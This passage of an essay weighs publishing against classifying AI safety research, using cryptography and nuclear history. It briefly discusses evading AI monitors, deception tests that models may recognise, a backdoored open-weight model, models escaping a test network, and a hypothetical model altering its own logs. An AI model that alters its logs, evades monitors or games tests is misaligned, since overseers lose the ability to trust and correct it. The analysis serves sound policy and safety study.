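Suppose a lab develops a method for monitoring its models, and the method has one serious flaw. Each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of finding it and a 95% chance of missing it. If the method is classified and eight cleared people review it, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. If the lab publishes the method and 100 people review it, the chance is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

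Cleared reviewers might do better than ordinary readers, since they may have paid time and full access to the model. But eight of them would match an open group of 100 careful reviewers only if each had about a 47% chance of finding the flaw. Assuming 100 careful reviewers is generous for most papers, however, and with 20, the chance that at least one finds the flaw falls to 64%.

Real reviewers are not independent either, because they often have similar training and tools and so tend to miss the same things. Suppose that reviewers with the usual training can't see half of all possible flaws, and that each has a 10% chance of finding any flaw in the other half. The average chance per reviewer is still 5%, but eight reviewers now have only a 28% chance of finding a given flaw, and 100 reviewers have only a 50% chance. Adding 900 more reviewers of the same kind would make almost no difference,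 while adding a few with different training might help a lot. Open publication can attract such people, because the lab doesn't need to know in advance who they are.

The example can also include an attacker who doesn't share the reviewers' blind spot and has a 5% chance of finding the flaw if the method is secret, or a 20% chance after reading the paper. The attack succeeds only if the lab hasn't fixed the flaw.

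| Outcome | 8 cleared reviewers | 100 open reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find the flaw, if they are independent | 34% | 99.4% |
| Reviewers find the flaw, if they share a blind spot | 28% | 50% |
| Attack succeeds: independent reviewers, every flaw they find fixed in time | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Attack succeeds: shared blind spot, every flaw they find fixed in time | 3.6% | 10% |
| Attack succeeds: no flaw fixed in time | 5% | 20% |

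Publication is much safer than secrecy if reviewers are independent and fixes are quick, but secrecy is safer if nobody can fix the flaw in time. With independent reviewers, the two policies are equally safe when about 82% of the flaws that reviewers find are fixed by the lab before the attacker can use them. Secrecy is also safer if all the reviewers share a blind spot that the attacker lacks, even when every fix arrives in time.

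Publishing a safeguard can help people who want to defeat it. But an alignment method can fail without an attacker, for instance because it stops working on a more capable model. In that case, publishing gives nobody an advantage over the lab, so the decision to publish should depend almost entirely on how it affects the chance of finding the flaw.

### Forecasts and plans for a locked-down project

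The best-known case for strict security at AI labs is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak to the Chinese government the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. He thought only the US government could help labs resist a determined foreign intelligence service. His proposals included security clearances and constant monitoring for staff, secure rooms for all researchers, strict separation of projects, and data centers with no outside connections.

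Aschenbrenner accepts that this would slow the labs down. No company wants to be 10% slower than its competitors, but he argues that the country would be better off with slightly slower progress it can keep to itself than with faster progress China can steal. He also argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, including perhaps an extra six months of alignment research at the critical moment, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. This is close to Bostrom's argument about the option to pause.

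The period Aschenbrenner gave for the leak ended in mid-2026, but it is hard to tell whether he was right. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets, and they are not. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as an OpenAI model from December 2025. Leaked secrets could explain this, but Chinese researchers could also have made similar discoveries themselves or learned from published work. American technology stocks fell sharply when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, yet Hastings-Woodhouse cites a later analysis suggesting that existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. Stolen methods may leave no public trace, so model scores cannot settle the question. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to impose a security crackdown eventually, but by late 2026 it had gone only as far as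 the voluntary partnerships in NSPM-11.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* names model weights and algorithmic secrets as two assets that labs must protect, but doesn't include safety research. If all research staff worked in secure rooms, though, alignment researchers could no longer easily discuss a problem with a colleague at another lab. Restricting fewer staff might avoid this, since Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough.

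In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In a study dated September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make such a project safer if the government took over AGI development and ran it centrally. The study draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and doesn't give the number of interviews or tally the answers. Its list of safeguards is useful, but Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable, and notes that experts disagree about the likelihood.

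Most of the proposed safeguards are meant to put critics inside the project. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts with the power to block the training of a larger model. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected danger, but would need approval from more senior people to extend the halt. Staff could send objections to a panel outside their chain of command, using a stand-in to protect their anonymity. A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe separately from the people managing the risks. These safeguards address the argument that the customer would be grading its own system, but they depend on people feeling safe to object. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nobody has tested whether whistleblower laws protect federal employees who use such dissent channels.

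The study makes one important exception to secrecy, for research on ways to verify that other countries are keeping to an AI treaty. This research would sit outside the core project and require less strict clearances. It is less sensitive than the models, and foreign scientists could take part. A similar argument could be made for much alignment research, but alignment researchers often need the strongest models, which verification researchers mostly don't.

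Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet make a complete, evidence-based case for the safety of models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause and wait for scientific breakthroughs. Outside researchers might be able to supply those breakthroughs if they knew enough about the problem.

### Ways to disclose part of the research

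A lab or an agency can also disclose research in part. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: publishing everything, publishing with the sensitive details removed, sharing those details only with vetted outsiders, or delaying release while announcing at once that the work exists and why it is restricted. A committee that includes an outside expert would choose the level after considering who might misuse the material, how much harm they could do and whether redaction would be enough. It would also set a date or condition for reconsidering its choice. The committee's members would sign a public log, and anyone could challenge the decision before a new panel.

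A lab could use the exception to hide whatever embarrasses it, which is why Navaie includes the log and the appeals. Defense work poses a harder problem because such a committee has no authority over classified information. The agency would decide, and it might classify even the fact that the research exists. The scheme would work best for a lab's own research, and for the unclassified part of a government project if the contract provides for it.

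Another option is to give outside reviewers security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to designate federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess frontier models. These centers already have secure facilities and AI experience, and they don't depend on developers for money because their outside work is limited. The federation admits that an extra assessor would require time and resources. A more basic objection is that the Pentagon sponsors these centers, so they would be independent of the developer but not of a major customer. University researchers with clearances and their own funding would be more independent, but there would be few of them. Governments have already tried outside reviews of secret ciphers and nuclear weapons safety.

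Delayed release gives developers time to prepare defenses before attackers learn of a problem. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. If developers delay releasing a safety method, other labs keep training models without it. Waiting a few weeks to repair a problem would rarely do much harm, but the ten-year default for classified information would outlast the usefulness of most AI research. Any delay therefore needs a short deadline and someone outside the project who can enforce it.

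The last option is to publish how a test works and withhold the questions. Other researchers could then criticize the design, and developers couldn't train on the answers. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the questions were good. A test of hacking skill might contain only easy problems, or a faulty answer key might mark dangerous answers as wrong. Testers could reduce this problem by giving the full set to a second team and publishing retired questions, except those that would still help someone build a weapon. The questions may also leak during testing, because a model that runs on its developer's servers has to receive them there. To prevent that, the developer would have to hand over the model's weights or promise not to record the test, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it kept that promise.

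## What the history of cryptography shows

Cryptography is the science of codes, and until the 1970s governments did nearly all of the serious work on it in secret. Then university researchers began to publish. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to slow them down and mostly failed. We can now compare what the secret and open researchers knew and when they knew it. The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies, because many of their successes, and any harm that publication did to them, are still classified.

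### Attempts to control open research

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the sender and receiver had always needed to share in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a scheme, now called public-key cryptography, that removed this need. Each person publishes one key for others to use and keeps a second, related key private.

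In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that papers at its coming cryptography symposium might break arms export law. Meyer worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) but gave only a home address. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the IEEE went ahead anyway, although professors presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director that month, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

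In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that three Seattle engineers planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October. Inman later told Congress that a board of the NSA's most senior staff now had to agree before the agency asked for such an order.

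These episodes suggest that researchers can resist pressure when the legal case is weak and the press is interested. But the people who resisted were mostly professors whose universities supported them. An AI company that wants to keep a defense contract would have more to lose, and it could decide not to publish a paper without anyone outside the company knowing.

Inman first sought a new law, and NSA lawyers drafted a bill to let a board restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, but it had no real chance in Congress. He then tried persuasion, starting with a hostile audience of Berkeley faculty. The discussion made no progress for an hour, until the vice chancellor asked his colleagues to suppose that Inman was telling the truth and to say what they would do about it. In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director and warned that uncontrolled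 publication posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests."

Meanwhile the agency had some success through research funding. In 1980 it objected to National Science Foundation grants for Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA public-key cipher, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to hold back any result that might need classification while officials reviewed it, for up to 60 days. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that clause and negotiated different wording. The grant condition still bound one leading researcher, whereas the letter to the IEEE had changed little, which is one more reason to watch the publication terms in AI contracts.

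The compromise came from the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary; none of them had sought a clearance for the work. In 1981 they proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser, but was free to ignore its conclusion.

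Hellman, one of the NSA's fiercest critics, voted for the plan. Only Davida dissented. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful against real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory.

By 1982 authors had sent in about 46 papers. The NSA saw a security problem in two, and Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. The scheme was still running in 1994. That year a panel of the ACM, a society of computer scientists, found that the NSA had made few requests, mostly for minor changes, though at least one author had agreed not to publish (ACM 1994). The panel saw no lasting chilling effect. Davida's fear of compulsion did not come true, and cryptographers now routinely post papers without asking the NSA first.

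A later case suggests that it matters which officials review research. Three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, found a way to prove one's identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already presented the idea at conferences when the United States imposed a secrecy order on their patent application, as Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. The NSA apparently helped get the order lifted, and Shamir thanked the agency. Officials who understand a field may restrict less of it, because they can see what is already public or harmless.

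Voluntary review might therefore suit some AI safety research, such as papers on how to remove a model's safeguards. But Wallerstein warned against assuming the scheme would work elsewhere. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The government had one agency that knew the subject very well. AI safety has far more papers, and no agency has a comparable lead over the labs. The NSA worried most about a single "blockbuster" paper that might slip past review, and a voluntary scheme offers little protection against an author who doesn't take part.

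### What secret researchers knew first

James Ellis, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, proposed public-key cryptography in 1970, before Diffie and Hellman did. His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out a version of RSA in 1973, four years before researchers outside GCHQ did, and Malcolm Williamson soon added the method that Diffie and Hellman would publish. GCHQ revealed none of this until 1997, as NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* acknowledges. Ellis died a few days before the announcement, Schneier (1998) noted in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. His two papers from 1970 stayed secret until GCHQ's director released them in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

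Secrecy delayed the public discovery by only a few years, since outsiders made it independently. It seems to have hurt GCHQ more, because its staff didn't develop the idea very far. In December 1977 Ellis wrote that many people feared impersonation would make the method unusable. Anyone can look up a published key and send a message with it, so the key doesn't show the recipient who sent the message. Diffie and Hellman had already suggested a solution, the digital signature, in their 1976 paper. Around 1980 NSA staff were still listing the method's drawbacks, including its very long keys, and weren't ready to call it the future. Companies outside the agencies were soon building products around it. By 1991 the customers for RSA's signature technology included Apple, IBM and Microsoft, according to the ACM panel.

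The same could happen to a classified alignment method. The people who found it might see it only as a solution to one agency's problem, while an outsider would see a use for it in every model. Rediscovery could also take longer than it did for public-key cryptography. Mathematicians needed only pencil and paper, but alignment researchers may need a frontier model, which only a handful of companies have.

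The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a better example of insiders knowing more than outsiders. IBM developed this cipher around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data. The government published the full algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read encrypted messages.

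The actual secret was differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack that academics hadn't yet discovered. DES scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds, using small lookup tables called S-boxes. In a differential attack, the attacker gets the system to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows that difference through the rounds. The same key acts on both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares the inputs to an S-box. Some differences lead to particular later differences more often than they would by chance. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

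In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, eventually explained how IBM had prepared for this. The designers required that in any S-box, at most eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference produce the same output difference, so a pattern gets through each S-box it affects at most a quarter of the time. They also tried to make every pattern affect at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If one treats the S-boxes as independent, the chance of a pattern getting through all 19 is at most (1/4)^19, or about one in 270 billion.

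Academics caught up about 16 years later, when Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their later attack on all 16 rounds required the target's own machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. IBM had said nothing since 1974 because, after talks with the NSA, it concluded that explaining the design would reveal the attack and end the United States' advantage over other countries.

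So the insiders had made DES stronger, and the theory of a trap door appears to be wrong. A Senate committee had investigated the charge in the 1970s and cleared the NSA, but this did little to calm the critics. Coppersmith's account was more persuasive because any cryptographer could check the published S-boxes against the design rules it gave. Reviewers with security clearances who approve a classified AI model may well be right, but outsiders may still have no good reason to believe them.

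However, the critics were right that the key was too short. The NSA had wanted 48 bits and IBM 64, and they settled on 56. Diffie and Hellman argued at the time that a wealthy organization could build a machine to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days. Outsiders had warned about this obvious attack more honestly than insiders, who knew more about the subtle one.

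NSA staff learned around 1980 that the agency would not say whether it could break DES, because a "no" would show foreign governments the upper limit of its skill and a "yes" would show the lower limit. An agency that attacks networks has a similar reason not to say what an AI model can or can't break into, even when the answer would reassure the public.

The secrecy also left other people's ciphers open to attack. Researchers used closely related ideas to break versions of FEAL, a Japanese cipher from the late 1980s whose designers apparently hadn't known what to guard against. This was partly the NSA's purpose, since it wanted to read foreign messages. The United States has much less to gain from foreign AI models that misbehave than from weak foreign ciphers, so the argument for keeping differential cryptanalysis secret doesn't apply well to alignment methods.

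### What outsiders found

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the device. Cryptographers have followed this principle ever since, and assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key. They do this because designs tend to leak, and replacing a design can take years, while replacing a stolen key takes only a moment.

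The principle doesn't require anyone to publish their cipher. An agency can design a cipher to survive disclosure and still keep it secret, so that attackers have to spend time learning how it works. The NSA reasoned this way. But if a secret cipher has a flaw, fewer people can find it, as several cases show.

The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with a court order could listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher. Before each call, the chip sent a short field of data that identified it to the police, and the chip at the other end would not work unless it received a valid field.

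In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories tested a prototype card that used the same scheme as the Clipper chip. He found that the check on the field police needed to recover the key was too short, so a user could try fake fields until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police couldn't recover the key. The NSA replied that criminals would have easier ways to avoid a wiretap. That was fair, but it was also an argument against the whole program. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the plan within a few years.

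Blaze needed the card and permission to experiment with it, but he didn't need to see the secret cipher. Outside researchers could likewise learn a lot about a military AI model if they could query it through an unclassified copy of the system, even if its training data and weights remained secret.

The government had tried to reassure people about Skipjack by inviting five outside experts to examine it in 1993. One was Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They had only weeks, so they relied heavily on the NSA's evaluation, though they also ran some tests themselves. They concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack and that Skipjack's strength didn't depend on its secrecy. Their report covered the cipher but not the system for giving police the keys, where Blaze found the flaw.

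After the NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, outsiders could check that judgment. Within months, Eli Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov had found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds. It was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody followed it with a practical attack on the full version. The five experts had been right, but the open analysis showed that the safety margin was very thin. It also produced a new method, based on differences that can never occur, that designers now use to test other ciphers.

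The Skipjack review is encouraging for the idea of giving outside reviewers clearances, because a panel of five with little time reached a sound conclusion about a narrow question. But the NSA had chosen a strong cipher, so the panel had nothing serious to miss, and the review doesn't show whether the panel would have found the flaws in a weak one.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on, was a bad design that people could read. The NSA wrote it, and NIST included it among four recommended methods in 2006. It contained two fixed values, and nobody explained convincingly how the NSA had chosen them. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever picked those values could have kept a related secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. They didn't accuse the NSA of doing this, and couldn't have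 proved it.

Outsiders found the danger in about a year, but the method stayed in the standard. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST removed it from the standard the following year. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. Researchers then found that the intruders had replaced one of the method's fixed values, apparently to exploit the weakness themselves.

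One lesson for AI is that outside scrutiny doesn't force anyone to act. NIST took six years to act on criticism that was public and technically simple. Another is that publishing a system doesn't mean publishing how it was made. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but if its developer trained it to misbehave on a rare signal, testers could easily miss this without the training data. An agency that tests a model for other people while hoping to exploit models itself would have the same conflict of interest as the NSA.

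TETRA shows how long a secret weakness can last. It is a radio standard from the 1990s that police, emergency services and some armed forces use in more than 100 countries. Nondisclosure agreements with manufacturers, rather than classification, kept its ciphers secret. Researchers at Midnight Blue, a small Dutch security firm, extracted the ciphers from a radio they had bought. In July 2023 they announced that one cipher, TEA1, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits, short enough for an ordinary computer to try every possible key quickly. The European standards body responsible for TETRA said the design had followed the export rules of its time.

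Some of the people behind the cipher must have known about the short key, but many buyers did not. They had trusted the cipher for about 25 years, and nobody can say how many attackers exploited the flaw. Midnight Blue told the Dutch authorities, then waited more than a year and a half to publish so that users could prepare. Some could install new software, while others had to add another layer of encryption. Later in 2023 the standards body decided to publish the ciphers.

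These cases are a biased sample, because researchers write about the secret designs they break, and a good cipher that stays secret doesn't lead to a paper. The cases show that experts working in secret sometimes leave or plant serious flaws that outsiders can find, but not how often this happens.

### The open competition for a new standard

When DES grew too weak, the government chose its replacement very differently, through an open competition. Landau (2015) argues in *Under the Radar* that by then the NSA had moved from delaying civilian cryptography to helping secure it. NIST announced its plan for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in January 1997, asked for comments on the requirements, and in September invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher. Designers had to publish the full algorithm, explain their choices, and let everyone use it without royalties if it won.

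In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates from 12 countries for the Advanced Encryption Standard. The designers then spent a year attacking one another's work. Cryptographers at the first conference found a weakness in Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, on the day its designers presented it. Researchers found problems in several others, and NIST compared the candidates' speed on hardware ranging from smart cards to large computers. It named five finalists in August 1999. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and the standard took effect in 2002.

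The NSA reviewed the five AES finalists and told NIST that all of them were strong enough for unclassified government data. It could have warned NIST about a flaw known only in secret without explaining the attack. In 2003 the government also approved AES for classified information, with longer keys for Top Secret. Nobody published a practical attack on the full cipher in the standard's first 20 years.

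The competition worked partly because each team wanted to break its rivals' ciphers, and breaking one made a young researcher's reputation. A good mathematician could also contribute with an ordinary computer. NIST could run a similar competition for systems that monitor AI agents. Teams would publish their monitors, attack one another's for a year, and lose points for each harmful act their own monitor missed. However, they would need access to strong models and money to run them, which the labs or the government would have to supply. A contest for the best alignment method would be harder to run because the judges would have no agreed way to score it.

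### How much AI safety research resembles a cipher

A cipher has failed to give its full strength if someone can recover messages without the key faster than by trying every key. This definition is precise, and any mathematician can verify a failure. The secret part of a cipher, the key, is also small and users can replace it, so the rest can be public. AI safety research varies widely in how far it shares these features.

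| Output of safety research | Can people agree on what counts as failure? | Does it still work when everyone knows the design? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed network for testing a model | Yes, the model reaches something outside it | It should |
| A capability test | Mostly, when tasks have checkable answers | Yes, if the questions stay secret |
| A filter for dangerous requests | Mostly, because experts can label the requests | In part, since attackers can practice on a copy |
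| A test for deception or sabotage | Only in part | Perhaps not, if the model recognizes it |
| An interpretability method | In part, because researchers can change the activity and watch the result | Usually, unless developers train models against it |
| An alignment training method | No | Usually, because it needs no secret |

The closed test network most resembles a cipher. Whether OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July 2026 was a question of fact, and such an environment should be safe even if its design is public. Capability tests also fit the comparison fairly well, with the questions serving as the key, though writing a good replacement for a leaked biology question is much harder than generating a new cipher key.

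Current filters fall short of Kerckhoffs's standard. The filter that Anthropic built with the Energy Department might be easier to evade if outsiders knew its list of indicators. A cryptographer would call that a weakness in the design. A safety engineer might reply that no known filter meets the standard, and that an imperfect filter with a secret list is better than nothing. I think both are right, but the engineer's argument justifies hiding the list only while engineers look for something sturdier.

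Tests for deception have a problem that cryptography never had. A language model can learn how the tests work if papers about them are in its training data, and models can already recognize some tests. By Kerckhoffs's standard, a good test should work even on a model that has learned its design, but few behavioral tests do. Classifying the papers would be a drastic way to keep them from models. A developer can instead leave them out of the training data, so that other researchers can still read them, although a model that can search the web may still find them.

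Alignment methods differ from ciphers mainly in that their failure is harder to define. Biham and Shamir could show how many rounds of DES they had broken. Someone who doubts an alignment method can show a case where the model misbehaved, but the developer can answer that the case was unrealistic, and neither can calculate how often it would happen in practice. Outside scrutiny is therefore less decisive than it was for ciphers, and a secret reviewer's approval is also less reliable, because that reviewer has no precise standard either.

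Weaknesses in code equipment may also need to stay secret for longer than weaknesses in AI models. In 1982 the NSA was planning code equipment that would stay in use until 2030, and some of its machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, so a published attack could have done damage for decades. AI labs replace their leading models within months. A weakness in a model may need protection only until its successor arrives, unless the military keeps the old model in service or the successor has the same weakness. If the successor does have it, other developers' models may have it too, and those developers would need to know.

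## What the history of nuclear research shows

Some nuclear physicists wanted secrecy before the government took much interest, as Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, pointed out in 1955. Mark and Scher quote him in their paper on classifying AI research. Cryptographers, by contrast, mostly resisted secrecy when the government asked for it. The nuclear cases are also more relevant to safety, because secrecy sometimes kept people from learning about a danger where they worked.

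### Szilard's campaign and the graphite measurement

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about nuclear explosives for years. He saw that if each split released more than one neutron, and those neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction could sustain itself in a reactor or a bomb. He wanted to keep the research from Nazi Germany.

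Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs Szilard's campaign from letters and interviews. In March 1939, Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and two leading British physicists promised support.

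Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. They doubted that every laboratory would comply, and a news service had wrongly reported that Americans had already published one of the French results. In April they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Several German physicists wrote to their government about it, and officially supported research began in Germany and Britain. The pact failed because one laboratory refused, although almost everyone else was ready to join. A similar pact among AI labs today would need to include the Chinese developers who release their models openly.

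A second attempt worked better because by then Germany was defeating France. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists. The committee held sensitive papers back from print, sent them to a few people who needed them, and expected to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

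The most famous secret from this period was a measurement of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. At Szilard's urging, their senior colleague George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish the result. German physicists made their own measurement in January 1941, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Situational Awareness uses the story to argue for locking down AI labs.

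Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. The German graphite was worse because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. After correcting the wartime data, Park and colleagues put the impurities at the equivalent of 6.6 parts per million of boron in the German graphite, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The German army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Making graphite also required coke, which German steelmakers badly needed. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and a published measurement would not have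 given Germany access to it.

The American figure would not have been entirely new to the Germans either. Fermi and Anderson's result matched Werner Heisenberg's 1939 prediction, and later work showed that their experiment had understated the absorption. But a measurement from Fermi would have carried more weight than a prediction, and in 1940 Germany still had time to look for purer material. The secrecy may have delayed the German program somewhat, but it probably wasn't decisive.

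According to Weart, the British also considered carbon an unlikely choice of reactor moderator, partly because French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to heavy water. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, took this as a sign that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If all the leading labs suddenly stopped publishing on one kind of AI research, foreign governments would probably notice.

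Everything Szilard wanted to hide would have helped someone build a reactor or a bomb. His campaign for secrecy is therefore a precedent for hiding methods that make AI more capable. It is a weaker precedent for hiding safety methods, which a worried physicist might have wanted even an enemy to have.

### What the staff at Oak Ridge didn't know

The Manhattan Project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the Army didn't tell most of the staff there what the work was for. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, later described a result of this secrecy in a lecture. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers moving large tanks of uranium solution, and they planned to handle the enriched material the same way.

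The Army knew roughly how much uranium metal a bomb would need and assumed smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram dissolved in water can be enough. An accident would probably have released a lethal burst of radiation rather than exploding like a bomb.

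Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with its calculations. He insisted that the plant's engineers needed to understand how neutrons behave, because a list of rules wouldn't help them in situations nobody had foreseen. The officer in charge agreed, and the engineers redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman told this story three decades later and may have misremembered or embellished some details. But the hazard was real. In 1958, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to substantial doses of radiation.

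The Army solved the problem without declassifying anything, by giving more people inside the project a need to know. A classified AI project could do the same. Suppose a lab's safety researchers discover that a model sometimes alters its own logs, but an agency restricts the finding to one compartment. The engineers who run that model on another classified network would then trust logs they should be checking. Someone like Segrè would have to see both groups' work to notice the problem, and strict compartments make that less likely.

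### RBMK reactors and Chernobyl

At Oak Ridge, nobody on site understood the danger. Some specialists had found the dangers of the RBMK, a type of Soviet power reactor, years before the Chernobyl disaster, but the reactors' operators didn't understand them. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains two defects.

The first flaw concerned the cooling water, which absorbs some neutrons. When more of it boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the power could rise and boil still more water. The second was in the rods used to shut the reactor down. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. If operators had raised a rod all the way, an emergency shutdown could make things worse at first, because as the rod began to drop, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor and briefly increased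 the power there.

In 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant showed that a power surge in one part of the core could damage an RBMK reactor. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the defect in the control rods. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and announced that he would change the design and restrict how far operators could raise the rods, but he did neither. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. During a test on April 26, 1986, the operators at Chernobyl created almost all of them, and the rods' descent was probably decisive in destroying the reactor.

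The IAEA found that the Chernobyl staff did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. They did know a resulting rule that required them to shut the reactor down if its margin of control fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the Chernobyl test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the staff thought the rule was there to keep power evenly distributed across the core. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the disaster and had reason to shift the blame, but the IAEA also says the operators didn't realize how much the margin mattered for safety. People are more likely to break a rule when they don't know what it prevents. That is a reason to tell the users of a military AI system why a restriction exists, even if the test that led to it is secret.

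It is less clear how much of this was due to official secrecy. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a passage posted online, reports that the authorities treated at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents before Chernobyl as state secrets and hid them even from plant managers. The IAEA instead blames poor communication among organizations, a weak regulator and a lack of independent safety reviews. Secrecy could have contributed to all three. But the plants did hear about the defect at Ignalina and nobody followed it up, so information alone would not have been enough.

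Foreign experts played an important part in exposing the defect after the accident. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials blamed the operators and didn't mention the problem with the rods. The IAEA's advisers found their account plausible. But some Western analysts struggled to reproduce the power surge in their models using the data released at the meeting. They looked for another cause and publicly suggested the effect of the rods, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. These analysts had no access to the plant or its records, but they could tell from a limited set of numbers that the official explanation was incomplete.

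### Radiation experiments
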